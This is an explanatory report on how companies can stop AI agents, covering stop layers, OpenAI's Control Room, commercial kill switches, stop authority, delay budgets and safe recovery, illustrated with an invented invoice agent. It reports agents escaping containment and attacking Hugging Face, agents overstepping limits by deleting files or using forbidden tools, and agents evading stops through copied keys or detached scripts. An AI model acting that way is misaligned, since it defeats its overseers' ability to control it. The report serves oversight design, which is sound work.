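| Credentials | New requests to applications that recognise the revocation | Use of unexpired tokens elsewhere; copied keys; orders already accepted | From seconds to the token's full remaining lifetime | A separate identity for each agent and a list of its credentials |
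| Network | New connections from the blocked machine | Open connections, unless the firewall drops them; work on other machines | Seconds | The machine's address, and a separate way in for administrators |
| Host machine | The programs that the administrator ends, or all of them if the machine shuts down | Work on other machines; programs that restart automatically | Seconds to a minute | A record of where the agent runs, and a way to disable restarts |

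A stop in the harness can take effect immediately or let the agent finish its current work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents the commands for Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. "Cancel" ends a running task, "drain" lets work in progress finish but starts nothing new, and "pause" stops new work and can also hold work in progress. For the invented invoice agent, draining would suit a planned update because the agent would finish its current invoice, but it would be the wrong choice if that invoice was fraudulent.

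OpenAI describes a related control for models that work on long tasks. A monitor reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. These pauses cause little disruption, so a company can use them on weak suspicion. They don't replace a kill switch, which has to be outside the harness.

Stops at the network and the host machine don't depend on the harness, but they have their own technical gaps. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so an agent with an open connection to the payment application could keep sending orders through it. On the host, supervising software often restarts a program that has ended, so a new copy of the agent may be running seconds later.

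Each row of the table therefore covers only part of the stop time, which is the time from the stop order to the agent's last effect in any system. An administrator could shut down the agent's machine in five seconds, but if the agent has scheduled a payment on another server for the next morning, the stop time is most of a day.

### How OpenAI's Control Room works

The most detailed public example of a stop at model inference comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company published on November 9, 2026. Control Room is a central service that tracks the jobs using models across OpenAI's research infrastructure and can cut any of them off from the models. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) goes through the procedure:

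1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, which records the job and returns an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs a model on graphics chips.
3. Before it answers, the engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission to run. If so, the model generates a response.
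4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next permission check, Control Room refuses, and the engine rejects the job's request.

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI's kill switch stops every model a job uses under the same identifier, so the job can't continue by switching to another model. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.

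*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because they have fewer and more uniform paths through their code. Many researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so that code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many companies are in a similar position, with several harnesses from different suppliers but only one or two model providers.

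OpenAI says that a job becomes unable to make further progress at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as saying that a caching layer causes the delay. A cache stores recent answers so that the central service doesn't have to handle every check. If it stored a permission just before the stop order, the job can keep using that permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

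The effect of a 35-second delay depends on how fast the agent works. At its normal rate of one payment every 2.4 minutes, the invented invoice agent would have about a one in four chance of submitting another payment in that time. If a fault made it submit one every two seconds, it could submit 17 more.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time people or monitors need to notice a problem and order the stop. In September 2026, before Control Room, OpenAI shut down one training run by hand about 2.5 hours after an alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

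The job can also take longer than 35 seconds to stop, because its own code can keep running. This may not matter much in a research job if the code does nothing without the model, but it can matter a great deal in a company. Suppose the invented agent writes and starts a script that submits a payment for each of 200 invoices. The script needs no further output from the model, so cutting off inference after the tenth payment would not prevent the other 190 or reverse the first ten. Similarly, if a single reply contains several tool calls, the harness can execute all of them after the model has lost permission to run.

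If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it works again, a design known as fail-closed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this mode already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the announcement and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which a stop order would not reach.

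The design is sound in principle, but this account of it, including the 35-second figure, comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent measurements of Control Room's performance, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often a stop followed a false alarm.

Companies that buy access to OpenAI's models cannot use Control Room for their own agents. Control Room covers research, and Raj reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers. A customer can build a similar checkpoint by sending all its agents' model requests through its own gateway.

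### Why a revoked credential may still work

If an administrator in the invented company disables the invoice agent's identity in the company's sign-in service, which issues access tokens, the agent may still be able to make payments for nearly an hour.

Many access tokens are self-contained. Each holds the agent's identity, its permissions, an expiry time and the sign-in service's digital signature. A payment application can check the signature with a public key it has already stored, and compare the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting the sign-in service. This makes the check fast, but the application can't tell whether someone has disabled the identity.

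If the service issued a 60-minute token at 10:00 and the administrator disables the identity at 10:05, the harness can't get another token, but the one it has will work until 11:00. At its normal rate, the agent could make about 23 payments in that time.

The simplest remedy is to issue shorter-lived tokens. At its normal rate, the agent could submit two or three more payments before a five-minute token expired. The harness would have to renew its token 12 times an hour, and the agent would lose access whenever the sign-in service was down for more than five minutes.

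Token introspection removes the need to wait for a token to expire. The payment application sends each token it receives to the sign-in service to check whether the token is still active, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. This adds one query per payment, which is trivial at 200 payments a day. An application that handles thousands of requests per second may need to cache the answers, and caching brings back a delay, as it does in Control Room.

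With continuous access evaluation, the sign-in service notifies applications when an administrator disables an identity, and they reject that identity's tokens even if the tokens have not expired. Both the sign-in service and the application must support this. Microsoft, which uses the method in its own services, allows up to 15 minutes for some notifications to take effect. Sign-in services can issue longer-lived tokens to applications that accept notifications, so an application that misses a notification may keep accepting a token for longer than it would have without the method.

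If the sign-in service and the payment application come from different vendors, they need a common format for these notifications. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides one. With it, one system can send another a signed security event, such as a notice that a session is no longer valid. The receiving system controls how it responds, so the example company should confirm that its payment application ends the session rather than only logging the event.

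For the invented company, five-minute tokens with introspection in the payment application would be a good choice. If introspection failed to detect a revocation, the token would still expire within minutes.

None of these methods helps with a fixed key, which many older applications accept instead of a token. Such a key often never expires, and it works for anyone who has a copy. If the agent can read the key, it can copy it into a script or a scheduled job, which will still work after the company disables the agent's identity. The company then has to replace the key in the application itself, which also cuts off any other program that uses the old key. Storing the key in the tool gateway is better because the agent never sees it. Some sign-in services can also bind a token to a cryptographic key held by the gateway, so a copied token is useless without that key.

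The harness can get a subagent its own token by exchanging the parent agent's token for a new one. Under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, revoking the parent's token does not automatically revoke the subagent's. The company should have its sign-in service record the original run's identifier with every token and, to stop the run, revoke all tokens with that identifier. The service must stop issuing tokens for the run before it revokes the existing ones, since the parent could otherwise obtain another in between. A subagent's token should never expire later than its parent's.

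### What commercial kill switches act on

Several vendors now sell products they call kill switches, but a buyer can't tell from the name where the product acts. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes its AI Kill Switch, launched on November 3, as a quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for wider containment of agents. In its press release, CrowdStrike makes the stronger claim that security staff can end an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. The company also says in the release that the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the endpoint being the computer on which the agent runs.

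EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) supports the narrower description. At launch, the product could block an agent's access to models through an AI gateway, while controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers were still in development. The launch version seems to act at the same layer as Control Room and to have the same gap, since a script the agent has already started can keep running without a model. A company considering the product should ask for a demonstration with such a script running.

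Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities, so it acts mainly on credentials. How fast it stops an agent depends on the tokens already in use. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* includes it among products that can block an agent. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* also mentions Microsoft's Agent 365, part of a set of tools for tracking what agents do, what they can access and whether they remain trustworthy. This tracking can reveal a reason to stop an agent, but a separate mechanism has to stop it.

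The Indian Express reports that Nvidia released an open-source platform in September to keep agents from breaking out of containment. Containment limits the environment in which an agent runs, and it works before anyone orders a stop. It also makes the other layers more reliable by blocking ways for the agent to bypass them. But an agent can still do harm within its limits, as the hypothetical invoice agent would if it paid the same invoice twice.

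Smaller vendors claim they can stop agents precisely. According to TechRadar, Straiker's product can suspend a single agent or withdraw its access to particular tools and data, and JetStream Security's can disable one agent without disturbing others. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. These descriptions don't include test results.

### The agent registry

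Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a practical objection to CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He said that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time". Parnes has a commercial interest in making this point, but it holds for every layer in the table, because an administrator can't revoke a key or shut down a machine without knowing which ones the agent uses.

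An agent registry is a list of a company's agents with the information needed to stop each one. For the invented invoice agent, the entry would contain:

- its identifier, its purpose and the person responsible for it
- the machines and vendor services on which it runs, and any software that restarts it
- the model provider and the account that its model requests use
- every tool it can call and every application those tools reach
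- every credential, with its issuer, its lifetime and the steps for revoking it
- the systems in which it can start subagents or schedule jobs
- other programs and people that a stop at each layer would also affect.

Individual runs and subagents start and end too quickly for people to maintain a list of them by hand. The harness can record them automatically under the run identifiers described earlier, in storage that the agent can't change.

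A registry is only useful if it is complete, and people forget to add entries. Control Room enforces registration by preventing any job without an identifier from using a model. The invented company could have its sign-in service refuse credentials to any agent without an entry. It should also look for agents that got around the rule by comparing the registry with the accounts in the payment application, the traffic through its gateways and the bills from its model providers. An unexplained bill may be the first sign of an agent that an employee set up privately.

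The administrators must be able to read the registry during an emergency. If it is on the network they have just cut off, they may be unable to find the remaining credentials, so they need an up-to-date copy outside that network.

### One agent or all of them

Stopping a single agent leaves the company's other work undisturbed, so administrators can do it on modest evidence. It works only if each agent has its own identity and administrators identify the right one. A fault may also affect several agents at once, for instance when they use the same model version or read the same altered supplier record.

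A company-wide stop avoids the need to identify which agents to stop, but it interrupts every agent, including those in the middle of a task. People may hesitate to use it because it is so disruptive, and triggering it by mistake can cause damage. After an outage of its services, OpenAI began work on a circuit breaker to prevent large unintended changes across its systems. A company-wide stop needs similar protection against accidental use, but an authorised person must still be able to use it quickly.

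Most companies would benefit from an intermediate option that stops every agent with a particular power. OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face incident, when, according to OpenAI, it paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code. In the invented company, suppose that 3 of 12 agents can submit payments and that a payment to an unknown account appears on the bank statement. The administrators can stop all three immediately while the other nine keep working, then restore two of them once the records show they were not responsible.

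Whatever its scope, the kill switch should not lock out the people and programs that have to deal with the consequences of a stop. The checker's read-only credentials must keep working, and clerks must still be able to make urgent payments by hand. If the company could stop its agents only by shutting down the payment application, clerks could not make those payments, and the company would lose its most direct way of seeing what the agents had done.

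### Fail-closed operation and availability

A fail-closed control stops the agent's work whenever the control itself fails. Suppose the invented company's tool gateway is available 99.9% of the time. In a year with 2,000 working hours, the agent would lose about 2 hours, which would delay about 50 invoices. If the agent also depends on the sign-in service and on a gateway for model requests, each with the same availability, it would lose about 6 hours in total and delay about 150 invoices, assuming that the failures don't overlap.

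The alternative is a fail-open control, which lets the agent continue when the control is down. This avoids the delays but leaves the agent running without a kill switch, possibly while something is going wrong. An attacker, or an agent trying to get around its restrictions, could also disable the kill switch by making the control crash.

For payments, the comparison favours fail-closed operation. Suppliers can usually wait a few hours, and a clerk can pay the urgent invoices, but one uncontrolled hour could mean 25 wrong payments, and the company might not get all the money back. The choice is harder when the agent's work itself prevents harm, such as blocking suspicious logins. For such an agent, a company can prepare a simple substitute, such as a fixed rule that blocks all logins from unknown devices until the agent is back.

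Caching is a compromise between the two. If the gateway caches permissions for 30 seconds, the agent can work through an interruption of the central service shorter than that, but a stopped agent can also keep working for up to 30 seconds. The company can't set these two limits separately, but it can choose a different cache time for each tool. The invented company might allow no caching for payments and five minutes for looking up purchase orders.

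The kill switch should also depend on as few other systems as possible. After its outage, OpenAI added safeguards so that its central control cluster would no longer manage the inference that serves its customers. The invented company could likewise run its tool gateway on separate machines from its agents, so that an overloaded agent can't slow down the gateway that has to stop it.

### Which combination covers the invoice agent

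The invented agent has five powers, and no single layer covers all of them. The table lists the main stop for each power and a backup that relies on a different mechanism.

| Power | Main stop | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Submit payments | The tool gateway rejects the agent's calls | The payment application refuses the agent's identity |
| Edit supplier records | The tool gateway rejects the agent's calls | The supplier database removes the agent's permission to write |
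| Send email | The tool gateway rejects the agent's calls | The mail server blocks the agent's account |
| Start a subagent | The model gateway rejects requests from the agent's run and every run it started | Administrators shut down the machines on which the subagents run |
| Schedule jobs | The scheduler suspends every job with the agent's run identifiers | The applications refuse the identity under which the jobs run |

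Blocking an agent at the tool gateway and revoking its credentials cover each other's main weaknesses. If a revoked token stays valid for five minutes, the gateway rejects the agent's calls in the meantime. If the agent can bypass the gateway, the application refuses its revoked credentials. Both fail if the agent has copied a fixed key and can reach the payment application directly. The company can prevent this with a permanent network rule that lets the payment application accept automated orders only from the gateway.

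Scheduled jobs need their own stop because they can outlast the agent. Bringing an interrupted run to a safe state also involves cancelling such delegated work.

Cutting off the model and shutting down the agent's machine are useful additions because they keep the agent from starting new work and from looking for a way around the other stops. On their own, they would not stop scripts and jobs already running elsewhere. If the invented company can build only part of the combination at first, it should start with the gateway, the credentials and the scheduler, because together they control the routes by which money leaves the company.

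One command should send the stop order to every layer at once, and each layer should act without waiting for the others. If the command revoked credentials only after the host machine confirmed its shutdown, a machine that didn't respond would leave the agent with working credentials. Administrators also need to see whether each layer has carried out the order, so they can finish by hand whatever failed.

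## Deciding who stops an agent, on what signal and how fast

A kill switch does nothing until a person or a program gives the stop order, and reaching that point can take much longer than the stop itself. The delay between the start of a fault and the agent's last wrong effect has four parts:

- detection, until a person or program notices the fault
- decision, until someone with the authority gives the stop order
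- propagation, until every layer has acted on the order
- work already in flight, such as payment orders in transit or a script that is still running.

Stop time covers only the last two parts.

### A delay budget for the invoice agent

Suppose a fault makes the invented agent send 12 wrong payments of €800 each a minute, a total of €9,600 a minute. The checker takes 4 minutes to detect the fault, and the staff take another 10 to decide to stop the agent. The table compares a cut-off that works within 35 seconds, the figure OpenAI gives for Control Room, with an access token that stays valid for another 60 minutes.

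| Stage | Time | Wrong payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 minutes | 48 | €38,400 |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 120 | €96,000 |
| Propagation, 35-second cut-off | 35 seconds | 7 | €5,600 |
| **Total with the cut-off** | 14 minutes 35 seconds | 175 | €140,000 |
| Propagation, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 720 | €576,000 |
| **Total with the token** | 74 minutes | 888 | €710,400 |

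If the company has only the token, it should shorten the token's lifetime first, because 81% of the wrong payments happen after the stop order. Once it has the fast cut-off, 69% of the wrong payments happen during the decision time. An instant switch would then prevent 7 more wrong payments, while halving the decision time would prevent 60.

These totals count payments when the agent submits them. The company may save some of the money by holding orders that the bank has not yet executed. But if the agent has also started a script with 50 payments left to make, and stopping the agent doesn't stop the script, the loss grows by €40,000.

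### When an alert does not lead to a stop

In the training run that OpenAI had to shut down by hand on September 20, 2026, most of the delay came after detection. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have followed but did not, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

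The staff may have assumed that the run was continuing because the system had detected no reason to stop it. A company can guard against this by having each alert show whether an automatic stop is due and whether it has taken effect. If the stop isn't confirmed within a minute, the person who acknowledged the alert should send the stop command manually.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, already set a rule for undecided cases. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the rule covered the September alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier than they did. A written rule is therefore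 not enough, and staff need to practise it in drills.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an earlier alert, in June 2026, also did not end the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

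Thirty minutes is too long for the hypothetical agent, because the fault would cost €288,000 in that time. The company can calculate its deadline by dividing the loss it will accept during the decision by the loss per minute. If it accepts €50,000, the staff have about five minutes to decide.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms faced the same problem before AI agents existed. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent share orders to the market. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

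A Knight technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the program and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarm and did not display the limit, so the people watching it had to know it already.

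The firm also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

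Knight's program contained no AI, but the invented company could easily repeat the mistake. If the agent starts making wrong payments, administrators will want to know why, but investigating for half an hour while it keeps running is expensive at €9,600 a minute. They should stop the payments first and then look for the cause.

### Which signals should stop the agent automatically

A company can cut the time it takes to decide to almost nothing by having some signals stop the agent automatically. The table lists four kinds of trigger for the invented agent.

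| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed wrong effect | Two runs pay the same account, which no supplier has confirmed | Automatic stop of the agent |
| Limit exceeded | The agent tries to make more than 10 payments in 10 minutes, when about 4 is normal | The tool gateway automatically refuses further payments |
| Lost monitoring | The checker has received nothing from the change log for five minutes | Automatic hold on payments; the agent may still read and match invoices |
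| Human judgement | A supplier phones to ask why the company has paid it twice | A clerk stops the agent's payments immediately |

A confirmed wrong effect justifies an automatic stop because the evidence is independent and the damage has already begun. But confirmation can come late. A bank statement that arrives once a day cannot trigger a stop within minutes, so the checker also needs faster sources, such as the payment application's own records.

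A limit works faster because the gateway handles detection, decision and blocking. In the example fault, the agent could make at most 10 wrong payments, worth €8,000, before the gateway blocked the next one. But a rate limit does not catch wrong payments made at a normal rate. An agent that makes one every 2.4 minutes would never reach the limit and could pay out €160,000 in a day. The company needs the checker to catch that kind of fault.

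When the change log sends no entries, monitoring may have failed, or nobody may have changed anything. To tell these apart, a program can make a harmless test entry in a dummy record every minute. If the test entries stop arriving, something is wrong with the monitoring, and the agent's payments should be put on hold because nobody can check them. After a short interruption, the hold can end automatically once the checker has processed every change it missed.

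Other signals are too ambiguous to justify an automatic stop by themselves. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for sudden spikes in the number of calls, unusually large data requests and repeated permission denials. Each can have a harmless cause. Repeated denials, for example, are expected just after an administrator changes the agent's access rights. The company could page a person when such a signal appears, and stop the agent if nobody clears the alarm within five minutes.

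The absence of an alarm from a language model that monitors the agent is also weak evidence that all is well. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its sabotage monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the result is not a detection rate for ordinary faults.

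### What false alarms cost

Whether an ambiguous alarm should stop the agent depends on how many alarms are false, which depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose the example agent makes 50,000 runs a year and 1 run in 2,000 has a fault that justifies a stop, which makes 25 faulty runs a year. A monitor flags 90% of the faulty runs, but also 1% of the sound ones.

With b as the base rate, s as the share of faulty runs flagged and f as the share of sound runs flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

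bs / (bs + (1 − b)f) = 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995) ≈ 4.3%

The monitor therefore raises 22 or 23 real alarms a year and about 500 false ones, or about two false alarms every working day. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of faulty runs. If 1 run in 200 were faulty, 31% of the alarms would be real.

Suppose each false stop costs €100 in clerks' time and late invoices. With about 22 false alarms for each real one, false stops cost the company about €2,200 per real fault. An automatic stop is worthwhile if it saves more than that per real fault compared with waiting for a person. It clearly does when a fault causes losses of €9,600 a minute. If the monitor mostly finds wrong payment terms in supplier records, which a clerk can correct at little cost, the alarm should go to a person.

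The company can also require a second signal. Suppose another check has the same error rates as the monitor and makes its errors independently. If the agent stops only when both raise an alarm, false stops fall from 500 a year to about 5, and justified stops fall from 22 or 23 to about 20. Four stops in five are then justified, but the company misses two or three more faults a year. The second check could compare account numbers with the confirmed list. A second language model that reads the same trace would not be independent enough.

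### Steering the agent instead of stopping it

The security company Check Point thinks a kill switch should be a last resort even when an alarm is real, according to the Finnish electronics news site ETN. Check Point says a company must stop one of its agents immediately and automatically if an attacker has taken control of it, because people can't react fast enough. But it thinks agents much more often pursue their own tasks too eagerly. An agent that meets an obstacle may use a forbidden tool or delete files without being attacked.

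In the second situation, a stop also destroys useful work, such as a half-finished software migration or a customer's request. Check Point adds that if security controls interrupt work too readily, users will look for ways around them. It proposes steering, in which a program compares each planned action with the agent's original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe alternative. In Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and let agents finish their tasks almost as often as they did without security controls. These research experiments did not test a commercial product, and Check Point has an interest in the result because it sells security software.

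The objection is reasonable for work that the company can correct. If the hypothetical agent proposes one bad merge among 50 supplier records, blocking that merge and letting the agent continue makes more sense than stopping it and leaving the database half merged. Steering could also reduce the number of false stops, and blocking one harmless action disrupts less work than stopping the agent.

Steering works less well against the payment fault. Each wrong payment looks like part of the agent's proper task, so a program that compares actions with the task may allow all of them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when a database made wrong changes in response to correct commands. Steering also requires the program to see an action before it happens, which it cannot do for a script running on another machine. In the first minutes of an incident, staff may not know whether an attacker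 has taken over the agent or the agent is just doing more than it was asked.

The two approaches can work together. The invented company could steer the agent away from wrong edits but stop it after three blocked actions in one run, because steering isn't working if the agent keeps looking for another way to do something forbidden. It could stop the agent immediately for any of the automatic triggers in the table.

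### Who may order a stop

Unless a stop is automatic, somebody must have the authority to order it and know that they have it. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) treats stopping as an institutional practice as well as a technical one, and asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts.

Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez also notes that anyone can press the button without cause, and that a sudden stop can injure people.

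Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, the system was not stopped. This is not a failure rate for company agents, because people are less likely to report an incident that someone stopped before it did much damage. For economic and informational harms where a stop had been possible, the main problem was that nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to intervene. For physical harms and for agentic systems, the main problem was a lack of technical capacity to stop the system. The invented invoice agent is agentic and could cause economic harm, so the company should prepare for both problems.

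The authority to stop should match the scope of the stop. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a kill switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The invented company has 12 agents, three of which can make payments, and could divide the authority as follows.

| What stops | Who may order it without approval | Who may restart it |
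|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent's payments | Any accounts clerk | The accounts manager |
| The whole invoice agent | Any accounts clerk or the administrator on duty | The accounts manager and an administrator together |
| All three agents that can pay | The accounts manager or the administrator on duty | The head of finance and an administrator together |
| All 12 agents | The head of IT or the deputy on duty | The heads of finance and IT together |

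Clerks get the power to stop the agent because they are likely to notice a wrong payment first, and an unnecessary stop of one agent costs little. The company should tell them in writing that nobody will blame them for a mistaken stop made in good faith. Otherwise they may look for a manager to approve the stop first, and a ten-minute search would cost €96,000. Someone listed in the table must be on duty whenever the agent can make payments. If nobody is available at night, the gateway should refuse payments then.

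The first warning may come from outside the company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. A supplier who receives strange payments can't order a stop, but the invented company can print on its payment notices the phone number of a clerk who can.

### Proving that a stop order is genuine

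If anyone could send a stop order, an attacker could halt the company's payments. A forged restart order is more dangerous because it would restart a faulty agent. The control that receives either order must therefore check who sent it and whether that person is allowed to give it.

Email is unsuitable for this because the example agent can send email, and an attacker could make it write in a manager's name. The company could instead give each authorised person a page with four buttons, one for each scope, which they sign in to with a physical security key. The page creates a signed order containing the sender's identity, the agent, the scope, the time and a unique number. The control checks the signature and rejects any number it has already processed, so nobody can record a genuine restart order and send it again later. It also writes every order to a log that the agent cannot access.

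These checks should add seconds rather than minutes to a stop. The person giving the order should be able to add the reason afterwards, and should not have to sign in again during the shift. The company also needs a way to order a stop when its sign-in service is down. It could keep in a safe two security keys that work only for stop orders, and have the control alert the head of IT whenever someone uses one. To check an order given by telephone, the administrator can call the person back on a number from the company directory. The administrator can hold the agent's payments on their own authority while making the call.

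Restart orders can be slower than stop orders. Requiring two people to approve a restart makes the order harder to forge and reduces the risk that one manager, under pressure to pay invoices, restarts the agent too early.

### What belongs to the vendor and what to the customer

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut off AI that is part of purchased business software. The answer depends on what each can see and control. The invented company knows which payments are wrong, so it should decide when its own agent stops. It can revoke the agent's access to the ledger and the payment application itself. But if the agent runs on a vendor's machines, only the vendor may be able to end its process or the tools that run there.

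The company should therefore have a stop command that it can use without going through the vendor's support desk. At the rate in the example, a four-hour wait for support would allow 2,880 payments, worth €2.3 million, if the company had no other way to cut off the agent. The contract should state how quickly the command takes effect, which subagents and scheduled jobs it reaches, and whom to call if it fails. It should also require the vendor to preserve the records of interrupted runs.

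A vendor may also stop an agent without the customer's agreement. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. A company whose agents depend on one model should plan for such a stop. Its contract should require the vendor to report any stop immediately so that clerks can take over urgent work.

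### When the agent may work again

None of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies the conditions for resuming operation after a stop. Without such conditions, a company may restart an agent just because invoices are going unpaid.

OpenAI suspended internal access to a model for long tasks after problems with it, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions and gave users more control. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it had confirmed the repair and run more simulated attacks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned to replace the affected run with a new one. Training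 resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider.

The invented company can set similar conditions on a smaller scale. Before the accounts manager and an administrator restart the agent, they should know what caused the fault and have reproduced the fault in a test copy. The repaired agent must also handle the same invoices correctly in that copy. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can return with less power, for example by preparing payments for a clerk to submit. In either case, a clerk must first find out which interrupted payments went through.

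## Bringing interrupted work to a safe state

Stopping an agent halfway through a payment can itself do damage. Suppose the program behind the invented agent's payment tool records the €4,800 payment in the ledger and then sends the order to the bank. If the kill switch stops the program between these two steps, the ledger shows invoice 1043 as paid, but the supplier gets no money. Clerks rarely look at closed invoices, and a restarted agent would skip this one, so the company might not notice until the supplier sends a reminder.

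Someone therefore has to bring interrupted work to a safe state, where it does no further harm and people can examine it. Leaving this to the agent is risky. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied AppWorld runs in which an agent carried on after its code had changed some data and then failed. They confirmed a partial change in 145 of 200 sampled cases and could determine the outcome in 143 of those. The agent did harm in 30 of the 143. It repeated an effect in 20 cases, deleted existing data unrelated to the task in 4, and made a new wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product, in 6. In all 30, the damage remained when the run ended. After weighting the sample, they estimate that about 25% of such recoveries do harm (95% interval 16% to 34%).

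That rate may not apply to the invented agent. The interruptions were ordinary programming errors rather than stops, almost all the confirmed cases involved a simulated shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 cases came from models released in 2026. Some of the wrong orders may also have been planning errors that would have happened without an interruption. But the study is a good reason not to restart an agent by telling it to continue where it left off.

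### Hard and graceful stops

Machine designers face a similar choice between an immediate stop and a controlled one. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column of the table applies them to the invented agent, with access to company systems in place of electrical power.

| Category | Machine | Invented invoice agent |
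|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Every system refuses the agent at once, even in the middle of a payment |
| 1 | Controlled stop with power on, then removal of power | The agent can start nothing new; the payment program finishes its current step and then loses access |
| 2 | Controlled stop, with power left on | The agent finishes its invoice and waits, with its credentials still working |

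Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, but stays on the path in a category 1 stop. Similarly, stopping an agent abruptly can leave a payment half-recorded. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 can be used in an emergency, but category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. Likewise, a company should not leave a suspect agent waiting with working credentials.

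The invented company can combine a hard stop for the agent with a graceful one for the payment program. The tool gateway refuses all new calls immediately, while the program gets ten seconds to finish its records. At the faulty rate of 12 payments a minute, letting the agent run for those ten seconds would allow two more wrong payments, whereas this approach allows none beyond the one already under way. If the stop is due to a wrong account number, the program should finish the record but not send the money.

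A small change to the program makes even a hard stop less harmful. The program sets the invoice to "sending" before it contacts the bank, and changes the status to "paid" only when the bank confirms that it has the order. After a stop, a clerk can search for "sending" to find the payments in doubt. Sorting out each one takes a few minutes, while the fault in the earlier example costs €9,600 a minute, so the company should choose the hard stop if it is unsure.

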